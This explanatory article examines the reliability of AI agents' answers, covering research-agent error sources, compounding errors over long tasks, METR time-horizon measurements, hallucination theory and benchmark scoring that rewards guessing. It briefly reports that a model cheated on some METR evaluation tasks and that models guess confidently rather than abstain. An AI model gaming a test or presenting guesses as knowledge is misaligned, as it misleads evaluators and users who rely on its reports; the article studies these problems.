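# How reliable are AI agents' answers? Wrong answers, weak sources, compounding errors and misplaced confidence

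## How an AI agent produces an answer, and where it can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, searching the web, opening files or running code until it produces an answer. People use agents to write software, look up facts and compile cited research reports that would take a person hours of reading to produce. Many of the answers are right, but the wrong ones are hard to spot because the user sees only the finished text, and the mistake may have occurred dozens of actions earlier, in a search query or a half-read web page. Such mistakes can happen in ordinary use, without an attacker or any intent to deceive.

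### From language model to agent

A large language model (LLM) on its own continues a piece of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can draw on facts and patterns it learned in training, but it cannot look anything up. Extra software turns it into an agent. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

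Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software combines the user's request with standing instructions to form a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model responds with either a closing message or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. One request can take hundreds of these rounds. The loop stops when the model produces a message with no tool request, and the user receives that message as the answer. This stopping rule doesn't check whether the answer is right, so the model can write a confident closing message even after a failed search.

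Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It builds the prompt, runs the tools and passes on the final answer, and it can spoil an answer even when the model has done nothing wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) scanned the logs of 58 failed runs (complete attempts at a task) of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. In 26 of these runs, a content filter at the model's provider had crashed the directing agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

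The harness also gives the model instructions that the user never sees, including when to search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 825 of them and GPT-5.3-chat for 140. When the researchers gave GPT-5.3-chat's search instructions to o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, its searches fell from 634 to 478. The model mattered more than the instructions, but both affect whether an answer rests on sources or on the model's memory.

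The prompt must fit within the model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so the input limit is roughly 2,300 pages. A long task can fill even that, so before it does, the harness replaces the record of the work so far with a shorter summary, which engineers call compaction. Models also tend to recall details less accurately as the prompt gets longer, well before it reaches the limit. That loss is probably smaller than it was, since Anthropic reports that its Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens of work and improves its output by using its own notes. The final report comes from whatever the prompt holds at the end, which may be a few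 original pages, some notes, and summaries of the rest.

### One research request, from plan to report

A deep research agent searches many sources and writes a long report with citations. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of such systems, divides their work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and generating the report. In practice, the agent searches several times and plans again after each batch of results.

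Suppose a doctor asks one of these agents whether a certain drug reduces relapse in adults who have recovered from depression, and by how much. In this invented example, the main evidence is a trial of 400 adults who had each had at least two earlier episodes. Over a year, 60 of the 200 people on placebo relapsed (30%), compared with 40 of the 200 on the drug (20%). So in people with at least two earlier episodes, the drug lowered the risk of relapse by 10 percentage points, a third of the risk on placebo.

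The agent first makes a plan and turns the request into search queries, and at this step it can end up with the wrong question. If the query is "drug depression effectiveness", most of the results will concern people who are ill now and want relief from symptoms, and an agent could summarise those studies flawlessly without addressing relapse. Such shortening is routine. In the chat logs that Amani and colleagues collected from real users, nearly 80% of prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all the search queries had fewer than 10 to 15. The agent mostly drops padding, but it can also drop a condition. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, call this restriction neglect and give the example of a job search in which the agent ignores "full-time". Vague delegation has a similar effect. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes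 a lead agent that told its helpers to research the semiconductor shortage. One looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025.

Then the agent searches, and may settle on a weak source. A commercial health site that summarises the trial in two enthusiastic sentences may well rank above the journal article. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions of its research agent consistently picked content farms, sites that mass-produce pages to rank well in search engines, over academic papers. New instructions about source quality helped, but the problem persists in other systems. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google and examined the AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above the search results. The summaries leaned towards commercial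 health publishers and away from academic and government sites. An AI Overview takes far less work than a deep research report, but both depend on which sources the system selects.

Even if the agent opens the journal article, it can misinterpret a number. The results table lists a relapse rate of 20% for the drug group, and the agent records that the drug "reduced relapse by 20%", which is wrong whether the reduction is measured in percentage points or as a share of the original risk. Newer models read better, and Anthropic describes Fable 5 as able to extract precise numbers from detailed scientific figures. But the agent also has to identify correctly what each number measures.

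The agent then works from notes, because it cannot carry forward everything from the thirty pages it has read. Where a lead agent uses helpers, each may work through tens of thousands of tokens and send back a digest of 1,000 to 2,000. A condition can very easily get lost at this stage. The note on our trial might read "400 adults, one year, relapse 20% on drug, 30% on placebo", which is correct but leaves out the two earlier episodes. Anthropic warns in its guide that overly aggressive compaction can drop details whose importance only becomes clear later. Once the article is no longer in the prompt, the model cannot detect the omission unless it opens the article again.

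When the agent combines its findings, it may invent a detail. Suppose it has found a second, smaller trial to compare with the first, but its notes omit the second trial's length of follow-up. Comparisons of trials usually include this detail, and the model produces likely text, so it may write "both trials followed patients for 12 months."

Last, the agent writes the report and adds citations. In Anthropic's system, a separate agent adds the citations after the report is finished, by searching the documents for passages that match each claim. A citation can then point to the wrong page. For example, the sentence about 30% and 20% may be right, but its link leads to a review of the drug's side effects that contains no relapse figures. Zhan and colleagues tested six deep research agents and found such misattribution in 7% to 21% of claims, depending on the agent. They chose 100 tasks that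 were likely to cause hallucinations, so everyday rates should be lower.

Which stage does the most harm depends on how researchers count failures. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures in about 1,000 reports by type. They placed 28% in reasoning about the task, 33% in retrieval and 39% in writing, and invented content was the largest single type at 19%. These are shares of all failures in 2025 systems, not the rate at which reports fail. Wang and colleagues used Claude to annotate the logs of 95 failed runs and looked for the first error behind each failure. The median first error came 18% of the way through the run. These findings are compatible because a wrong question at the start affects everything after it, even if more failures occur during writing. Readers who see only the report will notice a misplaced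 link, which damages one sentence, far more easily than a wrong question.

### Three kinds of bad answer

The simplest bad answer is a false one. "The drug cuts relapse by half" contradicts the trial.

An answer can also be true but unsupported. "Relapse fell from 30% to 20%" is correct, but if the cited page doesn't give those figures, the reader can't confirm it there, and the agent may have got it right by luck or from memory. Agnoli and colleagues describe a real case in which a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The AI Overview told her to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that instruction. Its absence from those pages doesn't settle whether the advice is sound.

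An answer can also be true and properly cited but still misleading because of what it leaves out. For example, an agent might write "The drug cuts relapse by a third", which matches the trial exactly, without mentioning that the trial included no patients who had had only one episode. A doctor treating such a patient would wrongly conclude that the trial's result covers them.

These faults call for different checks. *DREAM* (2026), a paper on evaluating research agents, shows this in a small experiment with 15 pairs of claims, each pairing a correct claim with a plausible false one. Every claim had a citation that matched it. Replacing more of the correct claims with false ones did not change a standard citation checker's score, because every claim still agreed with its source.

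Missing support is a warning sign, but it is unclear how strong a one. Amani and colleagues found that claims with no basis in the search results scored poorly for factual accuracy. In their audit of AI Overviews, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited pages supported only 57% of the statements that carried a citation, yet they found no relation between how well an overview's statements were supported and how accurate it was. Amani's team compared single claims and Agnoli's compared whole answers, which may explain part of the difference. The overviews were also less complete than they were accurate, earning 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness on criteria written by physicians.

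### Hallucination, abstention and confidence

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood produced by a language model. They asked a model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong. Other researchers also count statements that have no basis in the material the model received, even if they are true. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) draws on this distinction between errors about the world and errors about the supplied text or instructions. For example, a report with 4 false statements and 3 that are true but have no basis in anything the agent read contains 4 hallucinations in the narrow sense and 7 in the broad one. The broad sense is more useful for agents, because they should work from sources.

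An agent abstains when it declines to answer or writes "I don't know". For example, one agent might answer all ten questions it is given and get seven right, while another answers seven of the same questions, gets six right and abstains on the other three. The first gives more right answers (7 against 6) but also more wrong ones (3 against 1). Which agent is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

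An agent that answers instead of abstaining can also give a probability that its answer is right, called its stated confidence. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates two qualities that stated confidence should have. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual success. If an agent states 80% confidence for each of ten answers, about eight should be right, and if only five are, the agent is overconfident. Discrimination is how well stated confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

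An agent can be well calibrated without its stated confidence separating right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose five of its ten answers are right. If it states 50% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell which five to check. If it states 95% for each right answer and 90% for each wrong one, it is badly overconfident, but a user who knows this pattern can tell exactly which answers are wrong.

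### Five views of the problem

Researchers disagree about how serious these errors are and what the main problem is. Some argue that long tasks must fail because even a small chance of error at each step compounds over hundreds of steps. Others reply that error rates are falling fast enough for agents to manage increasingly long tasks. Kalai and colleagues blame the incentives in training and testing, which reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as separate from ability, so a more capable agent is not necessarily more reliable. Still others see presentation as the main danger, because fluent prose and tidy citations make an unchecked answer look checked. Several of these views can be true at once. Error rates may fall every year while models keep guessing when they are unsure, and the remaining errors will still reach the reader in a polished report.

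## Whether small errors doom long tasks: two opposing views

Pessimists and optimists about long tasks use the same formula for an agent's chance of completing a task without error, but they draw different conclusions from it.

### The pessimists' case

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task. It gets two steps right with probability p × p, and n steps with probability p^n. At 95% per step, its chance of completing 20 steps is 0.95^20, or 36%. At 99% per step, its chance of completing 100 steps is 37%. These results are close because the agent averages one error per run in both cases. At 99% per step, it would complete 1,000 steps without error only about once in 23,000 attempts.

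In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this argument against large language models, applying it to single tokens. If each new token has some chance of taking the text outside the set of acceptable answers, and the text can never get back, then the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun thought only a major redesign of the models could fix this. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make similar assumptions about the steps of a task but draw a very different conclusion.

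Some experiments fit the pessimists' view. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, but the rules stay the same. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier tests in which the leading models of the time usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, which takes 31 or 63 moves. With more disks, their success rate fell to zero.

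An older result from imitation learning suggests that errors could do even more damage than p^n implies. In imitation learning, a program learns by copying an expert's recorded behaviour. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that one mistake can take such a program into situations that the expert never demonstrated. For example, if a program has learned to steer from recordings of a careful driver, a small steering error can take the car towards the edge of the road, where the driver never went. The program then has no example to copy and may well make another error.

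Ross and Bagnell put an upper limit on the number of steps a learner can be expected to get wrong. If the chance of a mistake in a familiar situation is ε and the task has T steps, the limit is εT². It grows with the square of T because a first mistake can happen at any step, and in the worst case the learner gets every later step wrong too. If ε is 1 in 1,000, the limit is 0.4 wrong steps for a 20-step task and 1.6 for a 40-step task. If errors were independent, the expected numbers would be only 0.02 and 0.04.

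This is a worst case, and a learner that can recover from its mistakes does much better. In 2011 Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, showed that errors may grow only in proportion to the task's length if the expert also demonstrates what to do in the situations the learner reaches. Language models first learn by imitating text, but developers now also train them by letting them act and rewarding good results. That training includes situations produced by the models' own mistakes, so although current agents' errors could still grow quadratically, the limit doesn't predict that they will.

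### The optimists' case

The optimists calculate how long a task can be before the agent's chance of success drops to a chosen level s. If p is the chance of getting each step right and H is the number of steps, setting p^H equal to s gives H = ln(s)/ln(p). For a 50% chance of success, an agent that gets 99% of steps right can manage 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can manage 693. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent handle tasks about ten times longer.

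| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 | 4 | under 1 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Sinha and colleagues argue that this relationship makes progress look slower than it is. For the 50% length to double from 1 step to 2, then 4, 8 and 16, accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. Each gain doubles the length of task the model can complete, but on a test of single questions the gains shrink from 21 percentage points to 4, so a reader of the scores might think progress was running out.

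They also tested how long models could keep going on a very easy task. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models needed no plan and no outside knowledge. Nearly all of them got the first step right, but when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per step would produce that result, and that rate is far higher than the model's first-step accuracy would suggest.

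So far this supports the pessimists, but larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, even where both were nearly perfect on a single step. Reasoning before answering made an even bigger difference. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 failed to complete four steps in one turn, while R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed over 2,100, and the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. The length at which models fail can therefore vary a great deal, even between models of the same period.

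### METR's time horizons

Adding numbers is very different from real work. For more realistic evidence, optimists point to measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the length of tasks that an agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. A two-hour horizon at 50% means the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent usually finishes several times faster than the expert.

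METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no such times, it estimates them. Each agent attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve gives the chance of success as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon (the human time at which the agent's chance of success is 50%) and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

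This method measures whole tasks, in which an agent can notice a failed test and try again, and it doesn't assume that errors compound according to p^n. If an agent succeeds half the time at a task that takes 1,000 actions, the horizon formula gives an error rate of 0.07% per action, but that rate includes only the errors the agent didn't correct.

The horizons have grown quickly. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, the 50% horizon rises from 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 5 hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. The horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for models since 2024. These rates depend partly on the choice of tasks, since METR's previous set gave 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024.

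By 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Of its 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written by a METR employee, puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR left out the tasks it had published, the estimate fell to just over 7 hours. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks.

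In June, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated. METR (2026) got 11.3 hours when it counted those runs as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It didn't consider any of the three a sound measurement.

In November, METR replaced this set with a harder one that includes much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the exact length is still uncertain.

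The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR had overestimated every human time by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long but would still double just as often.

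Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for them. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A minute of human work evidently doesn't correspond to a fixed number of equally risky steps.

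### From half the time to nearly always

Few people would rely on an agent that fails half the time, so the horizon at higher success rates matters more, and it is much shorter. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. If errors occurred at a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% one, or 44 minutes.

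Part of this gap comes from the shape of the curve METR fits. Agents occasionally fail very short tasks, and METR's formula can only account for those failures by flattening the whole curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours, which still left a large gap.

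METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at such levels to look similar. The constant-error formula gives a rough estimate of how long 99% reliability would lag behind 50%. It predicts that the tasks an agent can complete 99% of the time are only about 1/69 as long as those it completes half the time, and making up that difference takes about six doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents would become 99% reliable at a given length of task about 22 months after they first succeeded half the time. The gap in GPT-5's results was wider than the formula predicts, so the real delay may be longer.

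The horizons also come from tasks with a clear definition of success that a program can usually check. Much research and office work has no such definition. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports some progress on the design task, where the best model was borderline, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below the standard.

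Evidence from real workplaces supports the same view. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. According to Faisal, Naam estimated the 80% horizon on this work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

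Naam's comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the longer figures are extrapolated from other test scores rather than measured by METR on those models, and some of the tasks that staff gave the models may have been impossible. But these problems are unlikely to explain all of a ratio of more than 30. A week-long horizon on software tasks is a poor guide to how long an agent can work reliably on a vaguely worded research question.

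### What both sides assume

The formulas p^n and ln(s)/ln(p) rest on the same four assumptions: steps succeed or fail independently, every step has the same chance of success, every step is necessary, and the agent never corrects a mistake. None of these holds exactly for real agents.

METR's results for GPT-5 show the problem with treating success as a series of independent chances. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all six attempts at a task would succeed only 1.6% of the time. So the agent's 50% average mostly reflects a mixture of tasks it can do and tasks it can't. A very long job could carry little risk if the agent can do every task in it, but a single task it can't do would stop it every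 time.

The chance of success also differs between steps and can change during a run. For example, models tend to make more mistakes once their own earlier mistakes are in the prompt. If the chance of success falls later in the run, a forecast based on the first few steps will be too optimistic.

Many steps in a long task aren't necessary. A research agent that runs thirty searches can waste five of them and still find the right trial. But if it misreads the question at the start, as in the example of the doctor who asked about relapse, all thirty may be useless. The formula gives both mistakes the same weight. For many tasks, the number of steps that could ruin the result is much smaller than the total, so using the total as n in p^n underestimates the chance of success.

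The last assumption, that errors are permanent, is the most important one in LeCun's argument. An agent that runs its code, sees an error message and fixes the fault has undone an error. A small error rate at each step therefore doesn't by itself doom a long task, and agents that finish a day's software work in one run have already gone well past the point where many pessimists expected them to fail. But the pessimists are right that uncorrected errors still compound, and this matters most in work where nothing like an error message appears.

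### Correcting errors by voting

Meyerson and colleagues set out to show that AI can complete even a very long chain of steps if its errors are corrected. Their system, MAKER, solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves without an error. A model with a 1% error rate would normally be expected to fail after about 100 moves. Small models without extended reasoning were good enough for MAKER.

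The system divides the puzzle into single moves and calls a model separately for each one. The prompt contains only what that move requires, so the model doesn't have to deal with a long record of earlier moves. The system asks for each move several times, counts the answers as votes, and accepts a move once it leads every other by k votes. It also throws out answers with warning signs such as the wrong format, because a model that gets the format wrong may well have got the move wrong too.

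Voting works because independent samples rarely make the same mistake many times. To simplify the math, the paper assumes the worst case, in which all wrong votes go to the same move. The right move then wins with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k), where p is the chance that a single vote is right.

If each vote is right 99% of the time and the required lead is three votes, the system would choose a wrong move about once in a million. A puzzle with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, so the chance of a perfect run would be only 34%. A lead of four would raise it to 99%. Even if each vote were right only 90% of the time, a lead of eight would give about a 98% chance.

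The number of votes needed per move grows slowly as tasks get longer. At 99% accuracy, a lead of four takes just over four votes per move on average, or about 4.3 million model calls for the whole puzzle. Each further vote of lead makes a wrong choice about 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times longer needs only one more vote per move to keep the same overall risk of error. Four million calls is still a lot for a puzzle that a short program can solve, as the paper acknowledges. But the puzzle was meant to test whether a long chain of model calls could be made dependable, and the result is convincing on that point.

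The division into tiny steps is essential. If the system voted on blocks of 69 moves instead, with 99% accuracy per move, only half of the blocks would be fully correct. The wrong blocks would differ from one another, so the right one might still win the vote, but the system would generate many useless moves. If the wrong blocks all agreed, voting would be no better than tossing a coin.

Voting also depends on the right answer being more common than any single wrong one at every step. If only 40% of votes are right and the rest agree on the same mistake, requiring a lead of four votes cuts the chance of choosing correctly from 40% to about 16%, and requiring a larger lead cuts it further. High average accuracy doesn't prevent this, because a consistent misconception about one step is enough to spoil a run of a million otherwise perfect steps.

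Towers of Hanoi suits the method unusually well. Its steps can be defined in advance, each position of the disks contains everything needed for the next move, and any two correct votes are identical. Bookkeeping, data entry and converting file formats have some of these features. For such work, MAKER is strong evidence that a small error rate need not limit the length of a task.

Open-ended research has few of them. When an agent looks into the doctor's question about relapse, it has to choose its own steps and may change its plan after reading the first trial. Ten good search queries could all be worded differently, so none would get ahead in a vote that requires exact matches. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that judgement can be wrong too.

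Voting could still help with parts of the work. If the agent read the results table ten separate times and copied 30% as 20% in one of them, a vote would probably catch the slip. A vote would be less likely to catch a 20% relapse rate recorded as a 20% reduction if the table's wording led to that mistake in most of the readings. And if the agent's notes had already left out the fact that every patient in the trial had had at least two earlier episodes, all ten votes would be based on the same incomplete notes and could agree on a conclusion that doesn't apply to the doctor's patient.

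## The view that models guess because guessing is rewarded

The arguments about long tasks take an agent's error rate as given, but Kalai and colleagues try to explain where the errors come from. They argue that a model that learns only from text will produce falsehoods even if everything in the text is true. Further training could teach it to admit ignorance, they say, but most of the tests developers use to judge models give full marks for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know".

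### Why learning from text produces errors

In pretraining, developers train a model on an enormous collection of text. The result, a base model, gives every possible statement a probability, and training pushes these probabilities towards the frequencies of the statements in the text. Kalai and colleagues compare this with a task that looks easier, telling valid statements from false ones. In their test, half the statements come from the training text, which they assume for simplicity contains no falsehoods, and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A base model can take this test if we count it as judging a statement valid whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible falsehoods.

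A model that judges badly must also write falsehoods. Suppose it accepts 10% of the possible falsehoods. Each of these has a probability above the threshold, so together they make up at least 10% of what the model writes. Suppose it also rejects true statements that account for 10% of the training text. If the model matches the text overall, about 10% of its own output must lie below the threshold too, and nearly all of that will be false, because there are far more false statements than true ones. This model misjudges 10% of the test statements, but about 20% of what it writes is false. The general result is:

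error rate ≥ 2 × (share of test statements misjudged) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

Here δ is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large gap could fit the training text better just by rescaling some of its probabilities.

The model is least accurate on facts that follow no pattern. Spelling rules help with an unfamiliar word, but a stranger's name gives no clue to their birthday, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because the training text repeats it so often. To estimate how many birthdays the text leaves out, the paper uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species she saw, the chance that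 the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once, roughly 20% of the birthdays the model has to produce will be missing from that text.

The paper therefore predicts that a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts small corrections. With 100 million training examples, these would lower the minimum to about 18% if δ were zero. The model could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know", but a base model writes that only about as often as the phrase appears in its training text.

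None of this proves that every language model must hallucinate. A program that answered questions using a database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never state a falsehood, though its output would be a very poor match for ordinary text.

The theory also simplifies what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, by Kalai and Vempala, defined a fact as anything the source documents could contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinated whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors but still assumes that the training text contains only valid statements. Real text contains falsehoods that a model can copy, so the actual error rate may well be higher than the theoretical minimum.

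A model can have the facts it needs and still answer wrongly because it uses a poor method. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. The two models probably had similar training text, so V3's mistake came from its method.

### Why later training keeps them

The next stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant and removes many errors, including common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after this stage because developers want good scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and most benchmarks mark each answer simply right or wrong. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses gains about 30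 points and gives about 70 wrong answers. Under this marking, guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right.

The paper looked at ten popular benchmarks. Nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, used a ten-point scale, but its marking guide might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination. Developers have built separate tests for hallucination, but the paper argues that these can't achieve much while the best-known benchmarks reward guessing.

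"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes subtracting points for wrong answers. The test instructions would tell the model a confidence level t and the scoring: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, it scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is better than the 0 for "I don't know" only if p is greater than t.

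For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.) At 60% confidence, a model's expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. The expected score is zero at 75% confidence and 0.2 at 80%.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
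|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Some exams for people state a penalty for wrong answers, including the JEE, India's entrance exam for engineering colleges. A model can adjust how often it guesses if it is told the penalty. If the penalty is secret, a heavy one favors models that rarely guess and a light one favors models that guess often, so the ranking depends on a penalty the models could not adjust to.

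The paper has stronger evidence that right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing than that this reward causes models to guess. The arithmetic proves that guessing is the best strategy under such marking, and the survey of benchmarks shows how common it is. But the paper reports no experiment in which developers changed the marking, retrained a model and found that it guessed less.

### How a model comes to answer without knowing

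A model that has learned to decline questions can still guess, and research on models' internal workings shows how. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when they asked it about people. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features was active by default and led the model to reply that it couldn't answer. Features that respond to familiar names suppressed this group.

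When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name switched off the model's default of saying it doesn't know, and the model answered "basketball". When they asked about "Michael Batkin", a name they made up, the default stayed on and the model said that it didn't know. They then artificially activated the features for a known answer while asking about Batkin, and the model replied that he played chess.

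This mechanism can also misfire without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he didn't write. His familiar name probably switched off the default, even though the model lacked the particular fact. An agent could make the same mistake when asked about an obscure trial of a widely used drug, answering from memory because the drug's name is familiar.

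The study covers a few prompts on one older model, so newer models may work differently. But it supports the idea that post-training can teach a model to decline, since declining is the default in the assistant and not in the base model. It also suggests that better marking might not be enough, because a model can only withhold a guess if it has some internal signal that it is guessing.

### A benchmark that penalises guessing

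Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark designed to discourage guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models have no access to search, and the instructions tell them to say if they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A second model sorts the replies into right, partly right, wrong and not attempted.

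The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. This corresponds to t = 0.5, although the instructions don't state the penalty. At launch in November 2025, the highest score was 4.8 and only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all replies that were not fully right:

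hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

This formula excludes right answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not how often it fails. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 58% accuracy and an 11% hallucination rate for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the current version of the test. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would get 580 right and answer about 46 of the other 420 wrongly, so under 5% of all its replies would be wrong.

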